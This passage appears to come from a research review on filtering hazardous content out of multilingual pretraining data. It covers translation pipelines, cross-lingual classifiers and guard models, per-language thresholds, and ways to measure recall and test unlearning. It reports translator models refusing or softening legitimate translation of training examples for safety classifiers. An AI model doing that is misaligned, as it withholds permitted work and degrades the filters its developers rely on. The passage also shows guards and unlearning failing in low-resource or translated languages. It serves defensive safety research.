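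*HaloGuard 1.0* gives direct evidence that refusals to translate get into training data. The problem was noticed when a refusal in Swahili passed a check that looked for English phrases. The pipeline now compares the vector of each translation with those of 16 typical refusals and drops close matches. Real refusals had a similarity of 0.85 to 0.95 and genuine translations 0.40 to 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separates them well. Refusals typically remove 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in a language, and more in low-resource languages. The lost examples are probably the most explicit ones, which a filter most needs to learn from.

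Softened translations are harder to spot because they look like ordinary text. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) reports that language models' safety filters often tone down offensive expressions. A softened text that keeps its harmful label teaches the classifier to flag harmless text. The HaloGuard developers had a second model check whether each harmful example kept its intent, but in a trial on Amharic, that model rejected 29 of 30 translations that their other checks, including manual review, had found accurate. They switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so these languages get the least checking even though their translations are among the least reliable. One translation model produced repetitive loops in more than 27% of its Yoruba output.

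Some translators refuse to translate harmful examples, so the choice of translator makes a large difference. Older models could be inconsistent. *MultiSlav* (2025) describes one that translated a sentence about an exploding apartment into Polish but blocked it in Czech. When Al Sahili and colleagues tested 70 items in Thai, GPT-4o gave some refusal-like replies, while GPT-5-mini gave none under the instructions they eventually chose. Conventional translation programs seem less likely to refuse. Joshi and colleagues used Google Translate partly because it doesn't refuse, and *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a pipeline that sends all the unsafe examples to Google Translate for the same reason. Another option is to train a language model further on translation. In *Translate, then Detect*, this lowered Llama's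 refusal rate in every language, but toxicity detection improved in only 11 of 17, mostly those with plenty of text.

When a translator doesn't refuse hazardous text, it can translate it well. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used Google Translate on technical questions about hazardous subjects, and reviewers agreed with about 97% of the translations they sampled. A hazard filter's seed documents are full papers, so a translator has many more chances to get a term wrong than it does in a single question. But the proxy papers are published science, so a translator should be less likely to refuse them than an openly harmful request.

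### What translated text lacks

Even a faithful translation differs from what a native speaker would write. A page about paracetamol translated into French will use "paracétamol", while a French parent may write only "Doliprane", a popular brand name. That name may never appear in a classifier's translated training data. Translation also doesn't change a text's genre, so translated research papers don't show the classifier what a Russian technical forum or a Turkish school textbook looks like.

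Translation also changes tone. The HaloGuard developers found that models tend to turn slang and clipped internet messages into clean, formal prose, so they now have the translator identify the original's tone before translating and preserve it. Adapting the examples to another culture also helps a little, but it starts from English examples. Joshi and colleagues found that the rewriting model sometimes changed nothing or only superficial details, and they note that their method may miss kinds of harm specific to one culture.

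Technical terms are another problem, because a back-translation check can miss a mistranslation. If a translator renders "hot dog" in German as "heißer Hund" (a dog that is hot), translating it back gives "hot dog" again, so the example passes even though no German would use the phrase for a sausage. A specialist term translated word for word could pass in the same way, and the classifier would then learn a term that doesn't appear in real documents.

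Translated training data often contains no romanised or mixed-language text. Many Hindi speakers write online in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in the Latin alphabet. HaloGuard's translation instructions for Hindi require the Devanagari script and rule out romanised Hinglish, and its developers acknowledge that their guards cover mixed-language prompts only partly. Hinglish is also difficult to produce by machine. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, needed a separate translator for it when they trained a model to rewrite insults politely in 15 languages. Cleaning cut their Hinglish examples from 1,135 to 561, and the finished model scored 0.51 in Hinglish compared with 0.80 in French. A hazard filter only has to recognise such text, which should be easier than writing it.

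A test set made by translation can hide all these faults, because it has the same standard terms, tidy prose and single script as the training data. It may also contain untranslated examples. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 1.2% of their items were still in English after passing the automatic checks. In a Thai test set, such items would raise a filter's score without testing how well it handles Thai.

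Researchers disagree about how much translated tests distort results. Zhang and colleagues argue that translation is unlikely to explain their findings, partly because translation quality accounted for little of the variation in safety between languages. But they compared good translations of English prompts with bad ones. They agree that settling the question would require prompts written natively in each language. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also calls for benchmarks that go beyond translated English.

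*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats results on machine-translated prompts as a lower bound on the real problem. It cites the drop in guard scores that Abdullahi and colleagues found in African languages. But Google Translate also produced the test conversations in that study, and its errors may have made the guards look worse than they are. A translated test could therefore overstate or understate the problem, and which it does may vary by language.

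## Can a multilingual encoder or a model judge work in languages it was not trained on?

Translating training examples into every language on the web is impractical, and translation is least reliable for the languages with the least text. A developer could instead label examples in a few languages and rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies what it learned in one language to another.

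Most of the evidence comes from quality classifiers, which developers use to pick well-written, informative pages for training. Researchers have run these classifiers on real pretraining data in many languages, so they resemble hazard filters in scale and in the kind of text they process. The evidence is still indirect because these classifiers score quality rather than danger.

### How a score carries over to another language

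A multilingual encoder gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, even when they are in different languages. XLM-RoBERTa, which covers about 100 languages, learned to do this by predicting hidden words in text from all of them, so the English word "science" and the German "Wissenschaft" get similar vectors. A classifier trained on vectors of English text can then score German text, because it receives only the vectors.

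Suppose that a vector has just two numbers (the smaller XLM-RoBERTa produces 768) and that a classifier trained on English pages about volcanoes has learned this formula:

score = 5 × first number − 2 × second number

An English page about volcanoes with the vector (0.9, 0.1) scores 4.3, and an English cake recipe with (0.1, 0.8) scores −1.1. If the encoder gives a Basque page about volcanoes the vector (0.6, 0.1) and a Basque recipe (−0.2, 0.8), they score 2.8 and −2.6. The classifier ranks the Basque pages correctly without any labelled Basque examples. However, each scores 1.5 lower than its English counterpart because the encoder makes the first coordinate 0.3 lower for the Basque text. A threshold of 3 would therefore catch the English volcano page but miss the Basque one.

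A language can be missing only from the classifier's labeled examples, as Basque is here, or from the encoder's training data as well. Transfer is plausible in the first case. In the second, the encoder has little basis for representing the text's meaning, so it matters which languages the encoder was trained on. mmBERT, a newer encoder, covers more than 1,800 language-script pairs, counting a language written in two scripts twice.

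Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, compared XLM-RoBERTa and mmBERT by training small language models on pages selected with each encoder. With a classifier for educational value, the models averaged 41.1% on a set of benchmarks when the pages were selected with XLM-RoBERTa and 41.4% when they were selected with mmBERT. With another quality classifier, the averages were 41.5% for XLM-RoBERTa and 40.9% for mmBERT. But the test covered only English and the 20 languages with the most web text, where mmBERT's wider language coverage gives it no advantage.

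Most of the systems in this section leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small network on its vectors. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) needed about 4,000 hours on H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) to compute vectors for all their web text in 20 languages. Training a classifier on the vectors then took a few minutes on an ordinary processor. A developer who already has such vectors for a quality filter could add a hazard classifier with very little extra computation.

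However, Messmer and colleagues used only the first 512 tokens of each document, the most that XLM-RoBERTa can process at once. The opening of a page usually shows how well written it is, but a hazardous passage could come much later. A hazard filter would need vectors for every part of a document, as in the chunked scoring of O'Brien and colleagues, and this would take more compute.

### A guard model trained on 13 languages

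*CREST*, a guard model from the company Repello AI, was trained on labelled examples in 13 languages and tested on others. To choose the 13, its developers translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages, averaged the XLM-RoBERTa vectors for each language and used the averages to sort the languages into eight clusters. They picked one or two languages with plenty of text from each cluster and translated about 30,000 English training examples into the 12 chosen languages other than English. They trained the whole encoder along with the classifier.

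The table shows F1 scores for the larger version in English and in 11 low-resource languages that were not among the 13, including Hausa, Georgian, Icelandic and Thai. The third column is an average that is not in the paper.

| Benchmark | English | Average of 11 unseen languages | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.9 | 87.5 | 86.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| RedTeam-2K | 82.8 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
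| JBB, requests | 78.1 | 73.7 | 68.6 |
| JBB, requests with replies | 88.7 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.2 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| All six | 86.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 |

The overall loss is under two points, and the lowest score among the 11 languages was 82.6, in Icelandic. The smaller version's score dropped more in some languages, for example from 83.7 in English to 77.7 in Thai.

The averages combine two kinds of benchmark. The first three contain only harmful requests, so false alarms cannot lower the guard's scores, and on these it did slightly better in the unseen languages than in English. The other three also contain harmless examples, and on these it did about 3.5 points worse in the unseen languages. This pattern would be expected if the guard raised more false alarms in those languages.

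Thai is the clearest case. On RedTeam-2K, the F1 scores imply that recall was higher in Thai (79%) than in English (71%). On the JBB requests, the Thai F1 score of 68.6 is barely above the 66.7 that a guard would get by flagging everything, assuming half of the requests are harmless, as in the original benchmark.

The choice of training language also mattered. A version trained only on Hindi averaged 85.6 across 15 Indic languages, compared with 84.8 for one trained on Kannada and 78.0 for one trained on Sindhi. Even on Sindhi text, the Hindi version did slightly better than the Sindhi one (86.1 to 85.6). The encoder was pretrained on far more Hindi than Sindhi, and the Hindi translations were probably better. Training on Chinese helped less, averaging 82.7 on six Indic languages against 86.3 for Hindi. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to prepare good examples in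 one large language from each group than poor ones in every language.

All of these non-English test sets are machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark collected without translation, the larger version scored only 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. That benchmark covers local cultural norms, which have little to do with weapons, but the results show how far a guard's score can fall on a different kind of text.

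### Ranking French pages without French examples

Messmer and colleagues trained a separate quality classifier for each of their 20 languages. The examples of good text were mostly exam questions, chatbot conversations and instructions with answers, and the examples of poor text were random web pages. Many languages don't have enough good examples for this, so Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tried using classifiers trained on other languages. They trained one classifier per language family, used each to score the French part of a web collection, and compared its ranking with that of a classifier trained on French.

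The measure is Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The team used two pools of good examples, the original pool that the French classifier was trained on and an extended pool that adds more chat data, synthetic text and Wikipedia-based material.

| Languages of the training examples | Original pool | Extended pool |
|---|---|---|
| Romance, including French | 0.89 | 0.78 |
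| Uralic (Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian) | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Nordic (Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Icelandic) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Germanic, including English | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Slavic | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Indo-Aryan (Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Punjabi, Marathi) | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Romance, without French | not reported | 0.71 |

The Nordic classifier ranked French pages almost as the French one did, while a classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and other relatives of French scored only 0.71. However, the two results come from different pools. On the extended pool, where the 0.71 was measured, even the Romance classifier that included French reached only 0.78, so leaving French out lowered the score by only 0.07. Turki and colleagues suggest that the Romance classifier without French learned grammatical patterns of Spanish and Italian that don't quite fit French. The pool seems to matter at least as much as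 the language, though the experiment doesn't show why.

Swedish uses the same alphabet as French and has borrowed French words such as "garage", so Turki and colleagues overstate the distance when they argue that the Nordic languages share no vocabulary or grammar with French. The Indo-Aryan languages are a harder test because they use other scripts, and their correlations of 0.72 and 0.63 are probably a better guide to how well an English-trained classifier would rank text in Hindi or Thai.

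Other features of the training data may make transfer look easier than it is. The good examples have a recognizable format, such as a question followed by an answer, and Turki and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned this format instead of quality. A hazard classifier couldn't rely on format in this way, because hazardous documents have no common format. Many of the examples also seem to be the same texts in different languages, since the largest source contributes exactly 3,572,365 examples in each of dozens of languages.

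A high correlation across a whole corpus is also weak evidence of agreement on rare documents. If two classifiers rank 1,000 pages in the same order, except that one puts the only hazardous page first and the other puts it last, their Spearman correlation is still 0.994, even though the second classifier misses that page. Some real pages moved nearly as far. The French classifier put a page of psalms in about 333 millionth place, and the Romance classifier without French put it in 82,936th. In the other direction, the French classifier gave an empty shopping-cart page a score of 0.67, while the Nordic one gave it zero, which is more sensible. The French ranking is therefore an imperfect standard, and some disagreement with it is an improvement.

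The team also trained language models on the selected French text. The model trained on the Nordic classifier's selection averaged 41.5% on benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for the French classifier's, 40.6% for the Romance classifier's and 39.5% without filtering. Redrawing the French classifier's training examples at random changed the French result by 0.8 points, so the Nordic lead could be due to chance. For selecting good text, a classifier trained on languages from another family seems to be about as useful as one trained on the target language.

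### Learning from translated scores

Sabolčec and colleagues wanted to reuse existing English classifiers in as many languages as possible. They took a random 0.1% of the web pages in each of the 100 largest languages other than English and had Qwen3 32B, an open-weight language model, translate them into English. This produced about 5 million translations and took about 750 H100-hours. English quality classifiers scored the translations, and the team trained a small network to predict each score from the vector of the untranslated page. They also added about a million English pages to the training data. The finished classifier can score a Turkish page, for example, without translating it.

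The network trains on the original pages, which contain slang, genres and local subjects that translated training examples lack. Translating the whole collection would take about 1,000 times as long, or 750,000 H100-hours.

In pretraining tests, the new classifiers did about as well as the best existing multilingual one. Models with 8 billion parameters whose final stage of training used text selected by the new classifiers averaged 53.2% and 53.4% on benchmarks, compared with 53.4% for the existing classifier and 52.9% for unfiltered text. Smaller models did well even with a classifier trained only on English pages, although they scored 59.3% on a test of cultural knowledge, compared with 61.6% with the classifier trained on all the languages.

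The team then tested languages missing from the training labels. They had a language model write encyclopedia articles in eight languages, including Kazakh, Assamese and Basque, and compared the articles' scores with those of ordinary web pages. When a language was left out of training, the articles still scored higher than the web pages, but all the scores were lower. Adding more training languages improved the results. This is a fairly easy test, since an encyclopedia article differs from an average web page in many ways besides quality.

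For languages outside the 100 largest, the team compared the classifier with three model judges, which are language models that label documents using a written rubric. The correlation between the classifier and each judge was positive in every language tested, except Asháninka (spoken in Peru) with one judge and Hote (spoken in Papua New Guinea) with another. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even slight agreement gives a positive correlation. The judges may also handle these languages poorly, in which case both they and the classifier could be responding to layout, numbers or borrowed words.

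Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, give more precise figures for 35 European languages. Their method, JQL, trains small networks to predict model judges' scores from the vectors of a different encoder, Snowflake Arctic Embed. They tested the networks on translations of 511 English pages that people had rated for educational value. Networks trained on the test language had an average correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings. Networks trained only on the other 34 languages did almost as well, at 0.70.

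Irish, Maltese and Basque did noticeably worse, even with labels. Ali and colleagues attribute this to how little text in these languages the encoder was trained on. Basque has no known relatives, yet Sabolčec and colleagues got reasonable results in it with mmBERT. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that performance in an isolated language depends more on the encoder's exposure to it than on the language's relationship to others.

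Sabolčec and colleagues mention toxicity filtering as a possible next use of their method. A hazard filter could work the same way, with the English classifier of O'Brien and colleagues in place of the quality classifiers. The main obstacle would be that a random sample contains too few hazardous pages in many languages. If one page in 1,000 were hazardous (an invented rate), 5 million random pages would contain about 5,000 hazardous ones, an average of 50 for each of 100 languages. The smallest languages would have almost none, because the sample is proportional to the amount of text in each language. The developer would have to add pages that are more likely to be hazardous, for example those that a translated keyword list or an early version of the classifier had flagged.

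### When the ranking transfers but the threshold does not

Quality filters usually keep a fixed share of each language, so only the ranking within each language has to transfer. A hazard filter may lack this advantage. Messmer and colleagues kept the top 10% of Chinese, German and French pages, and larger shares of Arabic (56%) and Danish (65%) so that enough text would remain. Sabolčec and colleagues kept 10% of every language. If all Danish scores fell by half, a filter that keeps a fixed share would still keep the same Danish pages.

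A hazard filter may instead apply one fixed threshold to every document, as O'Brien and colleagues did with 0.0105 and as Anthropic did in a study discussed later. A given score then has to mean the same thing in every language, and there are signs that it doesn't. The cutoff score for the top tenth of French pages was 0.045 with the French classifier but 0.027 with the Nordic one. In experiments by Sabolčec and colleagues, scores also fell when a language was missing from the training labels.

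An invented example shows how much a shift in scores can affect a filter's accuracy. Suppose that in English, the scores of hazardous documents follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the scores of harmless ones follow the same curve centered on −2, and the threshold is 1. Suppose also that in another language, all scores move up or down by the same amount.

| Shift in all scores | Recall | False-positive rate |
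|---|---|---|
| Down by 3 | 16% | under 0.001% |
| Down by 1.5 | 69% | under 0.001% |
| None (English) | 98% | 0.1% |
| Up by 1.5 | over 99.9% | 7% |
| Up by 3 | over 99.9% | 50% |

In every row, a randomly chosen hazardous document has a 99.98% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen harmless one. Testing only the ranking would therefore show no difference between the languages, even though the coverage gap in the top row is 82 percentage points. It is also hard to predict which way scores will shift. They fell in the quality experiments, but the results of *CREST* suggest that its scores rose in unfamiliar languages.

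The remedy is a separate threshold for each language. One way to set the thresholds is to remove the same share of documents in every language. This requires no labels, but it assumes that hazardous documents are equally common in every language. Suppose the filter removes the top 0.3% in each language, and 0.1% of the German documents and 0.5% of the Russian ones are hazardous. Even if the filter ranked every hazardous document above every harmless one, two thirds of the German documents it removed would be harmless, and 40% of the hazardous Russian ones would stay.

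A developer could also score harmless English documents and good translations of them, then measure the average change in score. This requires no hazardous text, but scores for hazardous documents may change by a different amount, since the encoder was probably trained on few technical texts in a low-resource language.

The most reliable way to set the threshold for a language is to use real hazardous documents in that language. With 100 of them in Thai, a developer could set the threshold so that 95 score above it. The true recall would then probably lie between 90% and 98%. Doing this for 100 languages would take 10,000 hazardous documents. If one page in 1,000 is hazardous, a Thai speaker would have to read about 100,000 random pages to find 100. Reading the highest-scoring pages first would be much faster, but it would find the documents the classifier already recognizes, so a threshold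 based on them would seem to catch a larger share of hazardous documents than it really does.

### What a model judge adds

A model judge needs no labelled examples because it follows a written rubric, and the same English rubric can be used for every language the judge can read. The judge can also read a whole document and take account of details that a single vector does not capture well, such as whether a page explains a process or only mentions it.

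Ali and colleagues tested 12 judges on the pages that people had rated, giving them English instructions and asking for English answers. The best, Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.70 with the human ratings across the 35 languages. In the 13 languages that the main results list separately, its correlation ranged only from 0.68 in German to 0.72 in Polish. The smallest judge, Llama 3.2 3B, averaged 0.46 and ranged from 0.40 in Finnish to 0.60 in German. Larger judges weren't always better, since Gemma 2 did better with 9 billion parameters (0.68) than with 27 billion (0.64).

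These figures don't show how well the judges agree with native speakers, because people rated the English originals and the judges read translations made by DeepL or GPT-4o. The test measures whether a judge gives a page the same rating after translation, which is easier than judging a page that a Finn wrote for other Finns. The ratings are also subjective. Three people rated each page, and for about a fifth of the pages no two of them gave the same score. A rubric about weapons could be less subjective.

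All or nearly all of the languages are European, and most have plenty of text available. General language models did much worse in the African languages that Abdullahi and colleagues tested than in English, even when the policies stayed in English.

Judges can have threshold problems too. Gemma 3 27B ranked pages best but was relatively poor at matching the human raters' exact scores. A yes-or-no hazard judge could likewise rank documents correctly but use the wrong threshold, possibly a different one in each language.

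The other drawback of a model judge is the compute it needs. Judging by the sample that Sabolčec and colleagues translated, the full collection has about 5 billion pages. At the speed of their translation model, a judge of similar size would need up to 750,000 H100-hours to read it. The figure should be several times lower, because a judge writes a short verdict instead of a full translation. Ali and colleagues' encoder and small networks score about 11,000 pages a minute on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, so they would need about 7,600 A100-hours for the same collection.

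Whether a developer can afford a judge depends mainly on the size of the model it is training. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the judge reads each training token once, then roughly

cost of judging ÷ cost of training = judge's parameters ÷ (3 × trained model's parameters)

Screening the training data with a 27-billion-parameter judge would add about 130% to the compute needed to train a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues' (6.9 billion parameters), and about 2% for a model with 500 billion. These are minimum figures because they leave out the compute for generating the judge's written answers and for screening the many pages that the developer later discards for other reasons.

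A developer can use less compute by running a multilingual classifier on every page and sending only the highest-scoring pages in each language to the judge. If the classifier passes on 2% of 5 billion pages, the judge processes 100 million, which would take at most 15,000 H100-hours at the translation speed above. As with the English blocklist, the judge cannot recover anything the first stage misses. Unlike with the blocklist, the developer can choose what share of pages to pass on, and could send 5% or 10% in languages where the classifier's ranking is less reliable.

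## How can a filter's recall be measured in each language?

A developer needs to know that a filter is weak in Danish or Thai before it can lower the threshold in Danish or send more Thai pages to a model judge. A single recall figure for the whole corpus won't show which languages are weak. Suppose a test set contains 900 hazardous documents in English and 100 in other languages, and the filter catches 95% of the English ones and 20% of the others (invented numbers). It catches 855 + 20 = 875 of the 1,000, so its overall recall is 87.5%, but 80 of the 125 documents it misses are not in English.

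Trying to raise the overall figure also favors work on English, where recall is already high. Raising English recall from 95% to 98% would catch another 27 documents, while doubling recall in the other languages to 40% would catch only 20 more. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, recommends reporting results separately by language, dialect or script, and kind of harm. The brief is about testing chat models, but the advice applies equally well to filters.

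The sampling methods below are standard statistics, illustrated with invented numbers. The evidence on testing finished models comes mostly from research on unlearning, so it applies only indirectly to hazard filters.

### How many documents a test needs

The simplest way to measure recall in Thai is to collect hazardous Thai documents without using the filter, then count how many it flags. If the true recall is *r* and the documents are independent, the filter catches all *n* of them with probability *r*ⁿ. A filter with 90% recall would catch all of 29 documents with a probability of only 4.7% (0.9²⁹), so a perfect score on 29 documents supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that recall is above 90%. Supporting the claim that recall is above 95% takes a perfect score on 59 documents, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%.

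These are the smallest samples that can work, and a good filter will often fail a test this small. A filter with a true recall of 95% would catch all 29 documents only 23% of the time. If it misses one, the developer needs a sample of 46 documents to support the same claim of 90% recall. The documents also have to be independent. Twenty copies of a page count as one document, and twenty pages from a single forum may count as little more than one because they share so much vocabulary.

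Twenty-nine hazardous documents are hard to find by random sampling. If one Thai document in 10,000 is hazardous, a sample must contain about 290,000 documents to include 29 hazardous ones on average. At one minute per document, reading them would take about 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, for Thai alone.

Smaller samples leave a lot of room for error. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B with 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. On the 50 plainly worded requests, the unsafe rate in Hindi was 4%, with an interval from 1.1% to 13.5%. English had no unsafe replies in 75 requests, but a similar calculation allows for a true rate of nearly 5%. The other five languages had between five and eight unsafe replies each. Together they differ clearly from English, but the sample is far too small to rank them.

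### Finding hazardous documents more cheaply

A developer with a million Thai documents, for example, could reduce the reading by sorting them into bands by the filter's score and reading a sample from each band.

| Score band | Documents in band | Documents read | Hazardous among those read | Estimated hazardous in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 10,000 | 500 | 40 | 800 |
| Just below the threshold | 90,000 | 500 | 2 | 360 |
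| Far below the threshold | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Reading only 2,000 documents gives an estimated recall of 800 / 1,160, or 69%. The estimate is weakest in the bottom band, where finding no hazardous documents in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about three per 1,000. At that rate, the band would contain about 2,700 hazardous documents and recall would be 21%. Score bands measure mistakes near the threshold well, but they give little information about hazardous documents that the filter doesn't recognize at all, and in an unfamiliar script those could be most of the misses.

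In a pipeline like that of O'Brien and colleagues, documents that the blocklist doesn't pass on to the classifier never get a score, so the developer would have to run the classifier on them specially for the test. Scores from a separate multilingual model would probably make better bands than scores from the English classifier under test.

A developer can avoid the search by planting documents. The developer translates held-out proxy papers into Thai, mixes them into the raw web text, runs the whole pipeline and counts how many the hazard filter removes. The developer can also plant documents that a language model writes for the purpose, like those in Anthropic's synthetic test set. Running the whole pipeline matters because the language identifier may send a Thai paper to the wrong filter. A quality filter may also delete the paper before it reaches the hazard filter, which shouldn't count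 as a success for the hazard filter.

Planted translations can make recall look too high, because they tend to have standard terms and tidy prose, or too low, because some are mistranslated. *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* (2025) reports a human check of 100 pairs of English and translated questions in each of 16 languages. The translation kept the original meaning in 98% of the Spanish pairs, 95% of the Chinese, 91% of the Hindi and 89% of the Swahili. If 11 of 100 planted Swahili documents had lost what made them hazardous, even a perfect filter would appear to have a recall of 89%. Few translation errors would remove the hazardous content, since a paper mentions its subject many times. A native speaker can also check only the documents the filter missed for mistranslation, as with benchmark items.

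Planting papers that scientists wrote in the language would avoid translation errors. A Russian speaker could pick 59 virology papers by journal and subject heading, so the selection wouldn't depend on the words the filter looks for. This would work for Russian or Chinese but not for languages in which few scientists publish. The result would still apply only to research papers.

A developer could also search a full-text index, such as the one for Apertus. A native speaker would look up local names and spellings, read the hits, and check how many of the hazardous ones the filter had flagged. The index has to cover the text before filtering, because the only hazardous pages left in the final training data are those the filter missed. Searching that data can prove that a gap exists but cannot measure recall. Searching for well-known names makes recall look too high, because pages that name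 a substance outright are the easiest for a filter to catch, while searching only for terms that the blocklist lacks makes it look too low.

### Comparing two filters

Capture-recapture can estimate how many hazardous documents two filters have both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

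Suppose that people check the flags of two filters on the same Russian text. The first filter has 400 correct flags, the second has 300, and 120 documents appear in both groups. The second filter's 300 documents serve as a sample of all the hazardous ones. The first filter caught 120 of them, so its estimated recall is 120 / 300, or 40%. If its 400 correct flags are 40% of the total, then

hazardous documents = 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

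The two filters found 580 different documents between them (400 + 300 − 120), so both missed about 420 of the estimated 1,000. This estimate requires reading only the documents that at least one filter flagged, not a random sample. However, it needs a fairly large number of correct flags. If the second filter had found 30 documents and the first had caught 12 of those, the estimate of the first filter's recall would still be 40%, but the true figure could plausibly lie between 25% and 58%.

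The calculation assumes that a document missed by one filter is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. This is usually false for two filters built from the same English seed documents. Suppose there are 1,000 hazardous Russian documents, but only 400 contain a Latin name or English term that either filter can recognize. The first filter catches 320 of these, the second catches 300, and 240 are in both groups. The estimated total is 320 × 300 / 240 = 400, which omits the 600 documents that neither filter can recognize. The first filter's estimated recall is therefore 80%, while its true recall is 32%.

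The second filter should therefore work as differently as possible from the first. A model judge that reads Russian would pair better with an English blocklist than a classifier trained on the same papers would, and a list that Russian chemists wrote from memory would be better than a translated one. But if the filters differ so much that one finds mainly research papers and the other mainly forum posts, they will have few documents in common, and the estimate will be too high for the total and too low for recall.

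### Testing the trained model

O'Brien and colleagues judged their filter by comparing the exam scores of models trained with and without it, and a developer could make the same comparison in several languages. This measures whether the model learned the material, which is what matters most.

Measuring a filter's effect requires comparison with an unfiltered model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers left viral genomes out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by training it on those genomes, but without an unfiltered version, nobody knows how much the filtering had achieved.

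A low score from the filtered model can also mean that the model doesn't know the language well enough to answer any question. To tell the two explanations apart, the developer needs harmless questions in the same language, of similar difficulty and on a neighbouring subject. The table gives invented scores on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Language | Proxy questions, unfiltered model | Proxy questions, filtered model | Harmless questions, unfiltered model | Harmless questions, filtered model |
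|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 30% | 62% | 60% |
| Russian | 55% | 50% | 57% | 56% |
| Yoruba | 27% | 26% | 28% | 27% |

The filtered model's proxy score was lowest in Yoruba, but the unfiltered model could hardly answer the Yoruba questions either, including the harmless ones, so the test doesn't show how well the filter worked in Yoruba. In English, the filter lowered the proxy score by 30 points and the harmless score by only two. In Russian, it lowered the proxy score by five points and the harmless score by one, so most of the proxy knowledge got through.

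Skow and colleagues used a formula for unlearning that a filter's developer could adapt:

share of knowledge left = (filtered score − reference score) / (unfiltered score − reference score)

Their reference was a model that had never seen the facts. A filter's developer has no such model, because training one would require a perfect filter, so the developer must use the guessing rate instead. That gives 14% left in English and 83% in Russian. The Yoruba figure would be 50%, but it depends on a difference of one or two points, which is too small to be meaningful. In their analysis of how knowledge spreads, Skow and colleagues therefore counted a fact as accessible in a language only if training raised the average probability of the correct answer by at least 0.05, to 0.10 or more. When the question and answer were both in the language being tested, only 53.5% of languages met this standard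 on average, and 29.6% did for Llama.

An unlearning experiment shows how misleading a test can be when it includes no harmless questions. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) used school chemistry as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge, with history and law as the material to keep. They applied RMU to Llama 3.1 8B in English, Spanish and Portuguese, changing a different layer each time, and tested it in other languages.

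| Layer changed | German, chemistry | German, history and law | Hindi, chemistry | Hindi, history and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 58% | 64% | 23% |
| 2 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 9 | 1% | 49% | 0% | 20% |
| 30 | 69% | 58% | 65% | 23% |

Changing layer 2 and changing layer 9 look equally successful on the chemistry questions. The history and law questions show that changing layer 2 destroyed the model's ability to answer anything in German, while changing layer 9 removed the chemistry and left most of its other knowledge. But history and law are so different from chemistry that these questions wouldn't show if a method had erased all of the model's science knowledge.

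Closer matches exist in English. O'Brien and colleagues used school and college biology questions, leaving out virology because it overlaps with the proxy knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends WMDP with "boundary questions", which are harmless but close in meaning to the removed material. Translating both kinds of question along with the exam would give a matched test in each language. An easier check is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, which *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports across ten languages. It requires no questions, but a model can predict Hindi text fairly well and still be unable to answer a biology question in Hindi.

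The end-to-end test also can't show which language the leaked text was in, because a model may answer a Russian question with something it learned from Ukrainian text. And it requires an extra training run, which few developers will pay for at full scale. Testing smaller models would be cheaper, but they may score near chance in many languages even without a filter, and the results may understate the filter's effect. The paper on protein models cites Rathi and Radford (2026), who found that filtering lowered performance on the removed subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

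### WMDP in other languages

There seems to be no standard multilingual version of WMDP, the exam that O'Brien and colleagues used, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that public tests of knowledge about weapons are mostly in English. The clearest results on translated WMDP questions come from *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024). They used an unlearning method called LLMU to try to remove hazardous knowledge from Llama 3 8B, then reworded the questions, including by translating them, to see whether the knowledge came back. The last column is calculated from their figures.

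| Questions | Model | Correct, all questions | Correct, questions it answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, English | Original | 71.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
| Biology, English | After unlearning | 3.0% | 59.4% | 5% |
| Biology, Hindi | After unlearning | 37.4% | 48.6% | 77% |
| Cybersecurity, English | Original | 46.6% | 46.6% | 100% |
| Cybersecurity, English | After unlearning | 1.0% | 51.4% | 2% |
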